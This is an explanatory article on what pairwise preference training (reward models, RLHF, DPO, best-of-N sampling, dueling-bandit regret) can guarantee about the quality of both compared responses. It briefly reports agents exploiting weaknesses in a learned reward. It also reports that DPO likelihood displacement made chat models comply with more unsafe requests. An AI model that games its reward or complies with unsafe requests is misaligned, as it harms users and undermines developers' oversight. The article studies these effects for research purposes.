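# What pairwise preference training can guarantee about the quality of both compared responses

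## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and regret

Pairwise preference training teaches a machine-learning system, today most often a language model, from judgments that one output is better than another. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a training procedure uses many such picks to make the preferred kind of response more likely. Part of the theory comes from the statistics of the 1950s, and part from work in the late 2000s on search engines that learn from clicks.

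*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen et al., 2024) reproduces an example from ChatGPT. A user wants a script for a readiness check in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, and the script has to return 0 on success. ChatGPT offers two answers and asks which one the user prefers. Both scripts may work, and one has clearer comments. Only one may work, or neither might, and the user picks the one that looks easier to repair. In each case the user has to read both answers, and the developer receives the same record, that one answer beat the other.

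### Why comparisons and not ratings

In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as supplementary data, even though a rating from 1 to 5 would seem to carry more information than a choice between two answers. Comparisons suit questions with no correct answer. For example, Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different language model. Most people could say which poem they like better, even though few could justify giving either one a 4 out of 5.

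There is also some experimental support. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human judgments. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip. An average query took them three to five seconds, and an experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The researchers found that comparisons were easier for people than numerical scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people wanted. With about an hour of feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for by hand.

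Some interfaces record more than a choice. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models, and a public evaluation site, Chatbot Arena, that lets users declare a tie. But the scale measures how much better one answer is than the other, and developers usually reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training anyway. Ties also add little information about how good either response is. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good, then split the credit evenly between the clips, so their database recorded a tie between two successes in the same form as a tie between two failures.

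### From comparisons to a reward model

Suppose that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a utility $r(x,y)$, a number for how good the response is to the rater. Nobody observes this number. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects it with the choices that developers do observe:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

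The left side is the probability that the rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the utilities differ by 1, the rater prefers the better response with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who wins. The formula depends only on the difference between utilities, so the utilities have no natural zero point.

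A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns an estimate $r_\phi(x,y)$ of the utility, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Developers fit it to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons, each with a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

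A comparison adds $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss if the network scores the winner one point above the loser, and about 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with equal force. That force equals the probability the network had given to the opposite choice, so the scores change more when the network had given the actual choice a low probability.

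The model is an idealisation, and those who use it often adjust it. Under the unadjusted formula, a rater almost never prefers a response that is far worse. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater had responded at random. With that correction, a utility difference of 1 gives a win probability of 0.71 instead of 0.73. Lambert objects, more fundamentally, that a single utility makes sense only for someone with stable and consistent preferences, whereas real preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is put, and can be circular. The single score also has to reflect everything that influenced the rater, including length and tone.

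### From scores to a trained model

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The reference policy writes the responses, raters compare them, and developers fit the reward model to the results. Then the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its usual objective is to maximise

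$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term penalizes the new policy for moving away from the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over responses sampled from the new policy. If training makes a response ten times as likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the response needs an extra 0.23 points of reward to offset the penalty.

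The penalty exists because the reward model learned from comparisons of the reference policy's own responses, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. Liu and colleagues note that RLHF's performance is guaranteed only if those comparisons adequately cover the responses that an optimal policy would write. Developers can improve the coverage by having raters compare responses from the newer policy. Christiano and colleagues did this continuously and found that fresh comparisons kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

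Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy further. The policy generates $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores all of them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This requires extra computation, since $N-1$ of the responses are discarded.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with each probability measured relative to the reference policy. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry model, with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ in place of the reward score.

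### Bandits and regret

None of this determines which two responses a user should see while the system is still learning. Statisticians have studied a simpler form of that problem, called the multi-armed bandit, since the 1930s. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs and must decide which one to play with each coin. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the original motivation to clinical trials, where a doctor must choose one of several treatments for a disease to give the next patient.

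The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward that the learner lost by not choosing the best option every time. Let option $i$ have mean reward $\mu_i$, let $\mu^*$ be the highest of these means, and let $I_t$ be the option that the learner picks in round $t$. The expected shortfall after $n$ rounds (strictly, the "pseudo-regret") is

$$\bar{R}_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\mu_{I_t}] = \sum_i (\mu^* - \mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)],$$

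where $T_i(n)$ counts how often the learner picked option $i$. Say that one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 50%. A doctor who gives the worse treatment to 100 patients out of 1,000 has a regret of 10 cures.

The learner finds out about an option only by using it. Exploitation means choosing what has worked best so far, and exploration means trying something else in case it is better. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph on learning through interaction, shows why pure exploitation fails. In the example of the two treatments, the doctor might try each one once and, by bad luck, see the better one fail and the worse one work. From then on, the better treatment's recorded success rate is zero and the worse one's is above zero, so a doctor who always follows the records never tries the better treatment again and cures one fewer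 patient in ten on average.

One remedy is optimism. The learner adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less, and picks the option with the highest total. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that regret under such a rule grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and a learner with this property, called sublinear regret, ends up choosing the best option nearly all the time.

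### Bandits that learn from duels

An ordinary bandit learner observes its reward, such as whether a patient recovers. Search engines have no such signal, and clicks are an unreliable substitute because people tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) describes a 2008 study in which Radlinski and colleagues compared various absolute measures of usage with the known quality of search rankings. None of the measures was a reliable guide, but pairwise tests did better. In these tests, the engine interleaves the results of two ranking methods into one list, and the user's clicks indicate which method they prefer.

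Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, turned this into a learning problem. In each round, the learner picks two options and observes only which one wins a noisy comparison. They wrote the probability that option $w$ beats option $w'$ as $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon(w,w')$ and derived it from a hidden utility. When the link between utility and choice is the logistic function, their model is the Bradley-Terry model. They wanted the learner to end up near the best ranking method and to "never show clearly bad results in the process".

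That second demand makes the dueling bandit relevant to the quality of both responses. The people who supply the comparisons also use the search engine, so a poor ranking gives them worse results even if the learner gets a lot of information from it.

A companion paper by Yue, Broder and colleagues, *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, covers a finite set of options. Its example is a company that installs a search system on its internal network and has to choose among $K$ built-in ranking methods. Since nobody observes utility, the paper defines regret through hypothetical duels, using the fraction of users who would have preferred the best method to the ones displayed. If the best method would win 70% of duels against one displayed method and 60% against the other, their shortfalls, measured from 50%, are 0.2 and 0.1. These can be combined into one regret in several ways, some of which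 leave out the worse option.

These early papers assumed that preferences are orderly. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) relaxed the assumption about how the strengths of different preferences relate to one another. The journal version of the $K$-armed paper followed in 2012. The framework is now used well beyond search. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course lists uses such as recommending videos and tuning an exoskeleton's gait, and treats choosing a chatbot's responses as another.

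The problem translates fairly directly to language models. Liu and colleagues use its contextual version, in which each round begins with information that affects which option is best.

| Dueling bandit | Search engine, 2009 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Context | None (all queries count together) | The prompt |
| Option | A ranking method | A response |
| Comparison | Clicks on an interleaved list | A rater's choice between two responses |
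| Best option | The method that would beat the others | The response with the highest utility for that prompt |

The fit is loosest in the second row because a search engine can test the same two ranking methods on thousands of queries, while the same chatbot prompt and response may never occur together again. The learner therefore cannot simply count wins and instead uses a reward model to generalise from other prompts and responses.

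How much the quality of the displayed responses matters depends on who is comparing them. Liu and colleagues distinguish paid annotators from users with real questions. Annotators compare responses to improve a later model, so a terrible pair does no harm if it is informative, and the natural goal is to find the best policy with as few labels as possible. A user with a real question is like the patient in the clinical trial, and regret accumulates with every pair shown. Liu and colleagues say that ChatGPT must keep both responses good when it asks such a user to choose.

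Regret measures distance from the best option available, but the user with the Kubernetes question needs a script that works. Whether both scripts on the screen are acceptable depends on which responses are available, what the learner has learned and what objective it was trained on.

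## Why the preferred response may still be unacceptable

The acceptability threshold is the utility below which a response is unacceptable, whatever the rater compares it with. A developer cannot learn where that threshold is from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, however many they collect.

### The missing constant

Take any utility function $r(x,y)$ and add an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ becomes

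$$\sigma\big([r(x,y)+c(x)]-[r(x,y')+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big).$$

The two copies of $c(x)$ cancel, so $c$ can add 3 to the scores for one prompt and subtract 40 from the scores for another without changing the probability of any rater's choice. The reward model's training loss depends on the scores only through these probabilities, so it doesn't change either.

Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, two utility functions that give the same win probability for a pair must also give the same difference in utility. If they give the same win probabilities for every pair of responses to a prompt, they can differ only by a constant for that prompt, so that constant is all that the win probabilities leave undetermined.

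Suppose the threshold is 0 and two users each ask for a Kubernetes script. For prompt A, both scripts work, but one has clearer comments. For prompt B, neither script works, but one is easier to repair.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the better script | +2 | −1 |
| Utility of the worse script | +1 | −2 |
| Probability that the better script wins | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Margin | +2 | −1 |

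The margin is how far the best available response is above the threshold. Subtracting 3 from both of A's utilities gives B's, so the constant cancels as described above. A developer with a million comparisons for each prompt would know both win probabilities to about three decimal places but still couldn't tell which user had received working scripts. A system that always picks the better script gives the first user a working script and the second user a failing one.

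A trained reward model might score B's better script +4, but the raters' choices between B's two scripts did not determine that level. The level comes from the network's starting weights, its architecture and whatever it has generalised from other prompts. Reinforcement learning doesn't recover the constant either, because adding $c(x)$ to the reward raises the RLHF objective by the average of $c(x)$ for every policy, so the best policy does not change.

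### Accuracy and win rates

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the rater's choice higher. A model that gave the better script 10 and the worse script 9 in both pairs would rank both pairs correctly. Its expected accuracy would be 73%, the most any model could reach here, because raters pick the worse script in the other 27% of comparisons.

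Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. If the aim is to pick the best of several responses, passing the scores through any increasing function doesn't change the pick. That seems right for choosing among responses, but it also means that a model that ranks responses perfectly can give an unacceptable response any score.

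Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler reward model, an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. In more than 12,000 runs with simulated raters, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Although the classifier judges responses singly, it doesn't supply an absolute standard, because its training label still means "won". In prompt B, the script worth −1 gets that label 73% of the time.

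A win rate is the probability that a model's response beats a baseline's response, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose that for some prompt every response is either correct or incorrect, that the model is correct with probability $p$, and that the baseline is correct with probability $q$. The win rate is then

$$p(1-q)+\tfrac12\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p-q).$$

Two models that are always correct have a win rate of 50% against each other, and so do two models that are never correct. A developer who knows $q$ can work out $p$, but $q$ is an absolute measurement that the comparisons can't provide.

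Win rates do support strong guarantees of a relative kind. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study best-of-N sampling on a fixed prompt, with win rates measured against the reference policy. They ask how far its win rate falls short of that of some better policy $\pi^*$, and their bound uses two quantities. One is the pairwise error $\varepsilon$, which measures how often the reward model misjudges which of two typical responses is better, with half weight when only one of the reward model and the true utility has a tie. The other, $\mathcal{E}_M$, is the part of $\pi^*$'s probability that exceeds $M$ times the reference policy's probability. If $\pi^*$ gives 50% to a response that the reference policy writes 1% of the time, that response contributes 0.4 at $M=10$ and nothing once $M$ reaches 50. Up to a constant factor,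 the shortfall in win rate is at most

$$N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)+\mathcal{E}_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon)}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, because more draws make it more likely that at least one response is good. The first term grows, because more draws also make it more likely that the top score belongs to a response the reward model has overrated. Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower bound, which shows that in the worst case no method that only samples from the reference policy and scores the samples can beat a well-chosen $N$ by more than a logarithmic factor. They also give a variant that picks at random from the top $1/M$ of the samples, and its bound does not get worse as $N$ grows. Similar bounds hold against another baseline, such as GPT-4, if no response is more than $L$ times as likely under the baseline as under the reference policy.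 These bounds are larger by a factor of up to $L$, and it is an open question whether they have to be.

All of this holds for prompt B. Win rates and pairwise errors depend only on the ranking of the responses, so the bound is the same even if every response is unacceptable.

Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not limit the loss of expected utility. In a version of their construction with round numbers, a reward model gives the same top score to 10% of responses. A tenth of that group, or 1% of all responses, is worthless, and the pairwise error is just under 1%. A method that picks at random among the top scorers returns a worthless response one time in ten. This lowers the win rate by at most 10 percentage points, but it lowers expected utility by a tenth of the good responses' utility, which can be arbitrarily large however small the pairwise error is.

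They doubt that this second loss means much. They argue that if people only supply comparisons, there may be no true numerical reward beyond the ordering. This doubt applies more to numbers like +2 than to the threshold, since anyone can run a script and check whether it returns 0. They leave open whether one theory could cover both win rate and expected reward, whether similar guarantees hold for methods that adapt their sampling, and whether their variant is too cautious for practical use.

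### The least bad of N

Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of $N$ responses even if none is acceptable. If a share $p$ of the policy's responses to a prompt is acceptable and the reward model ranks perfectly, the chosen response is unacceptable with probability $(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is 5%, that probability falls from 95% for one draw to 19% for 32. When $p$ is 0.1%, it is still 97% after 32 draws, and when $p$ is zero, more draws don't reduce it.

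Imperfect scores make it more likely that the selected response is unacceptable. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) define a false acceptance as the selection of the least bad candidate when it fails a minimum standard. In their experiments, the number of false acceptances under ordinary best-of-N sampling more than doubled as $N$ rose from 1 to 32. Scoring errors can produce that increase, but a perfect reward model could not, because extra draws never lower the utility of the best response. If each unacceptable response independently has a 2% chance of getting a score that makes it look acceptable, the chance that at least one of 32 such responses does so is 48%. Best-of-N sampling favors these responses because it selects for high scores.

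Rho and Lee give the example of a customer-service chatbot whose candidate replies all comply with company policy but fail to help. The chatbot should pass the customer to a human agent, but it can do so only if it can detect that its best reply is not good enough. Their solution lets raters reject every candidate.

### Comparisons between different prompts

Raters could also compare responses to different prompts and say which one serves its own request better. If each prompt's utilities shift by their own constant, the probability that $y_1$, written for prompt $x_1$, beats $y_2$, written for prompt $x_2$, becomes

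$$\sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)+c(x_1)-c(x_2)\big).$$

This equals the original probability only if $c(x_1)=c(x_2)$. In the example, A's worse script beats B's better script with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, but the reward model that scored both pairs 10 and 9 would have predicted 0.27. If enough of these comparisons are made to link every prompt to every other, directly or through other prompts, all the scores are on one scale, with a single unknown constant for the whole dataset.

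The developer still can't locate the threshold without knowing that constant. Adding 5 to all four utilities gives 7, 6, 4 and 3, and subtracting 5 gives −3, −4, −6 and −7, with the same win probabilities. The developer now knows that A's scripts are better than B's but not whether any of them works. Even a threshold learned for one prompt might not apply to another. Rho and Lee assume that people demand more of an answer to a factual question than of a piece of creative writing.

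Sun, Shen and Ton recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. They expect fewer labeling mistakes because they assume that a rater is more likely to choose correctly when the gap in utility is larger. The full version of their paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), proves that if utilities for each prompt follow a normal distribution, gaps between responses to different prompts are on average at least as large as gaps within a prompt. Responses to different prompts vary for the same reasons as responses to one prompt, and also because the prompts have different average utilities.

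The larger utility gaps between responses to different prompts also make labels more accurate, at least for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions. In one of Sun and colleagues' numerical cases, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and doubling the variance of utility raises this to 72.5%. Comparing across prompts would double the variance if average utility varied as much between prompts as utility varies among responses to a single prompt.

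The experiments in the 2025 paper used six language models and two public conversation datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model, used in place of human raters, labelled 40,000 pairs for each run. Sun and colleagues then had each newly trained reward model pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and measured how much the score from the existing model improved. Training on cross-prompt pairs improved this score more than training on same-prompt pairs.

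To find out why, they scored ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. When the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked responses, the reward models often failed to improve on the base model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When the pairs consisted of the best and worst responses, cross-prompt pairs helped less. Random pairs, the kind developers collect, had an average score gap close to that of the middle-ranked pairs.

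These results are about ranking. The test picks among responses to one prompt, so it doesn't check whether scores for different prompts are comparable or whether the chosen response is acceptable. A simulated rater can also score any response to any prompt equally easily, while a person may struggle to say whether a fine poem is better than a mediocre script. The theorem excludes this difficulty by assuming that a rater's accuracy depends only on the gap in utility between the two responses.

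Raters label pairs more reliably when one response is much better than the other, but those labels provide little information about how much better it is. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound for the estimated difference in reward that contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is close to the probability that one response wins. The factor is 4 for an even match and about 101 at a win probability of 0.99.

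### How DPO can make both responses less likely

The same prompt-dependent constant drops out of DPO's loss. Let $\ell(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a response, which is positive if training has made the response more likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) gives the reward that corresponds to a policy as

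$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the loser's reward from the winner's removes the last term and leaves the DPO loss for a pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(x,y^+)-\ell(x,y^-)]\big).$$

The loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-ratios grows, and the gap can grow while both responses become less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of 10%. One trained policy gives the preferred response 20% and the rejected one 4%, while another gives them 5% and 1%. In both cases the preferred response is five times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But under the second policy, the total probability of all other responses, which no rater has compared with anything, rises from 80% to 94%.

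*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that after DPO training began on Pythia-410M, a small open model, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses could both fall even as the model got better at separating them, while probability shifted toward outputs in which the model already had high confidence.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and examined which responses gain the lost probability. They call it benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their simplest test, each prompt contained a statement and asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed. They first trained each model on the preferred words, then applied DPO to a single prompt with one pair of words. They repeated this for ten prompts and averaged the results.

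Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never". Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" also reduced "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but there the probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". Earlier researchers had attributed such drops to limited model capacity, long responses or large numbers of training examples. None of these is necessary, because the drops occurred here with a single prompt and a pair of one-word responses.

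Razin and colleagues start their explanation with how a language model scores words. The model turns the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and has another vector for each word. A word's score is the inner product of its vector and the prompt's. A DPO step moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, which raises the score of every word whose vector points in that direction.

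In a made-up case with two dimensions, the first of which represents agreement, let "No" be $(-3,1)$, "Never" $(-4,0)$ and "Yes" $(3,1)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(1,1)$. A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by $-3+1=-2$, that of "Never" by $-4$ and that of "Yes" by $+4$. "No" has gained relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained relative to both. Subtracting two similar vectors cancels most of what they share, which here is disagreement.

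For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from their theory, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $S^+$ and $S^-$ be the sums of the vectors that the model computes at each word of the preferred and the rejected response. The score is $\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\|S^+\|^2$, and a higher value predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. They tested this by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, and in the sets with the lowest scores the preferred responses became more likely. Earlier work had suggested the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other as a warning sign, but it did not usefully predict displacement.

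The safety experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that displacement can make a model's responses worse. They had two chat models each write two responses to every unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and the researchers used a second reward model to choose the preferred refusal. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out test prompts. The models therefore complied with more unsafe requests after training, even though both responses were acceptable in most of the training pairs. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement is often harmless in other settings, since DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models.

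Mathematics may be another exception. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Only a few of the possible responses to a mathematics or reasoning problem are correct, so any probability that a correct response loses during training is likely to go to a wrong one.

Some remedies change the loss. DPOP subtracts a penalty from the gap when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference policy. In the two-policy example, the gap before multiplying by $\beta$ is $\log 5$, or 1.61, for both policies. With a penalty weight of 5, the gap stays at 1.61 for the policy that raised the preferred response to 20% and drops to −1.86 for the one that cut it to 5%, so the two policies no longer have the same loss. Another remedy adds a term that directly rewards a high likelihood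 for the preferred response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* instead replaces the Kullback-Leibler penalty from which DPO is derived with divergences from a different family.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the troublesome pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores, which raised refusal rates by more than the added likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that, training again lowered refusal rates. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and proposes MixDPO, which keeps them and trains on the data in a planned order. In the paper's own comparison, MixDPO did better than both DPOP and the added likelihood term. That comparison measured general alignment performance, whereas Razin and colleagues measured refusals, so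 filtering may still be the better choice for safety data.

These remedies aim to keep the preferred response likely, or at least to stop its probability from shifting to something worse. That helps when the preferred response is a refusal of an unsafe request or a correct proof. But on prompt B the preferred response is the script worth −1, so a remedy that works as intended makes the model more likely to write it.

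## Which definitions of regret cover both responses

Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, but it cancels out of the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Regret uses only such differences. For the prompt $x_t$ in round $t$, let $y_t^*$ be the available response with the highest utility. The shortfall of a response $y$ is

$$d_t(y)=r(x_t,y_t^*)-r(x_t,y),$$

which is zero for the best response and positive for any worse one. If a learner shows responses $a_t$ and $b_t$ in each of $T$ rounds, the shortfalls can be added up in three ways:

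$$R_{\text{weak}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\{d_t(a_t),d_t(b_t)\},\qquad R_{\text{avg}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d_t(a_t)+d_t(b_t)}{2},\qquad R_{\text{strong}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{d_t(a_t),d_t(b_t)\}.$$

The smaller of two shortfalls is never more than their mean, and the mean is never more than the larger one. Because neither shortfall is negative, the larger is also at most their sum, which is twice the mean. Adding over all rounds gives

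$$R_{\text{weak}}\le R_{\text{avg}}\le R_{\text{strong}}\le 2R_{\text{avg}}.$$

A learner's strong regret is at most twice its average regret, so low average regret guarantees low strong regret. Low weak regret doesn't guarantee that either of the other two is low. Suppose that in each of 10,000 rounds, a learner shows the best response beside one that is 3 units worse. Its weak regret is 0, its average regret is 15,000 and its strong regret is 30,000.

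### What papers mean by strong regret

Papers don't all define strong and weak regret the same way. Yue and colleagues, who introduced both terms in 2009, measured each displayed method's shortfall as the best method's probability of beating it, minus 0.5. Their weak regret is the smaller of the two shortfalls, and their strong regret is the sum. If the best method would win 70% of duels against one displayed method and 60% against the other, the round has a strong regret of 0.3 and a weak regret of 0.1.

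They interpret strong regret through the fraction of users who would prefer the best method to one of the displayed methods picked at random. Here that fraction is 0.65, which is 0.15 above an even split, and the sum is twice that excess. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* uses the mean instead of the sum and calls it the more common definition. The factor of two matters when counting bad responses, although the paper points out that it made no difference to the earlier analyses, which ignored constant factors.

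*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), gives the mean as the usual definition of regret and offers the maximum as a stricter version and the minimum as a more lenient one. All three are defined using win-probability gaps.

Other definitions of regret ignore the size of the shortfall. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) count one unit of weak regret when neither option is the best, and one unit of strong regret unless both are. They also define a utility-based version, in which strong regret is the mean of the two options' shortfalls. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, use the all-or-nothing version and note that the gap-weighted version is zero for exactly the same pairs.

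Average regret in utilities is the main measure in Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*. Verma, Dai and colleagues, in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, use it too, for the contextual version of the problem. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) also take a mean, but they express preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. Their gaps are twice the usual win-probability gaps, so the mean of two of them equals the sum that Yue and colleagues used. (They measure regret against the strongest reply to the learner's choices in each round, which is at least as demanding as measuring it against the best option.)

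### When a bad second response matters

Chen and Frazier choose between the definitions by asking what the user does with the pair. Weak regret fits when the user takes one option and ignores the rest, as when a food-delivery app recommends restaurants or a streaming site such as Twitch lists broadcasters. These recommendations succeed if they include the user's favourite. Strong regret fits interleaved search results better, because the combined list improves if both rankings are good.

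*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* makes a similar distinction. It recommends strong regret if a poor option makes the whole pair seem worse or if two good options are better than one, and weak regret if the better option largely determines the quality of the pair.

The worse of two chatbot answers matters more in some cases than in others. A user who asks for a Kubernetes script can run both versions and keep the one that works, losing only some time. A parent who asks how much of a medicine to give a child can't test the answers and may follow the worse one. If one response gives dangerous instructions to someone who wants them, the harm doesn't depend on which response that person marks as better.

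Weak regret assumes, in effect, that the user ends up with the better response. Ailon and colleagues also define a regret for the response that the user actually chooses. They prove that its expected value is at most the average regret, provided that the user is more likely to choose the better of two responses. If the user chooses the better response with probability $p\ge\tfrac12$, the expected shortfall is

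$$p\,\min\{d_t(a_t),d_t(b_t)\}+(1-p)\max\{d_t(a_t),d_t(b_t)\},$$

which puts at least as much weight on the smaller shortfall as the mean does. The result lies between weak and average regret.

Suppose the learner shows the user the best response and one that is 1 unit worse, and the user chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. Weak regret is 0, but the user picks the worse response 27% of the time, so the chosen response has an expected shortfall of 0.27. Average regret is 0.5 and strong regret is 1.

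If the second response is 3 units worse, the user picks it less than 5% of the time, and the expected shortfall of the chosen response falls to 0.14. As long as the best response is one of the two shown, the expected shortfall never exceeds 0.28 under this model, however bad the other response is. This is a good argument for weak regret, but it relies on users almost never choosing a terrible response. If they choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed about their raters, they still pick a response that is 20 units worse 5% of the time, which makes the expected shortfall one unit.

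### From regret to a count of unacceptable responses

Suppose that in every round the best response exceeds the acceptability threshold by a margin of $m$. An unacceptable response is below the threshold, so its shortfall is greater than $m$. Any round that shows one adds more than $m$ to strong regret, and no round subtracts anything. If strong regret is at most $R$ and $N$ rounds show at least one unacceptable response, then $mN<R$, and therefore

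$$N<\frac{R}{m}.$$

If strong regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 200 and the margin is 0.5, an unacceptable response appears in fewer than 400 rounds, or 4% of the total. Without further assumptions, this bound can be improved only negligibly. For example, a learner could show the best response beside one that is 0.501 units worse in 399 rounds and show only best responses in the rest, which gives a strong regret of 199.9.

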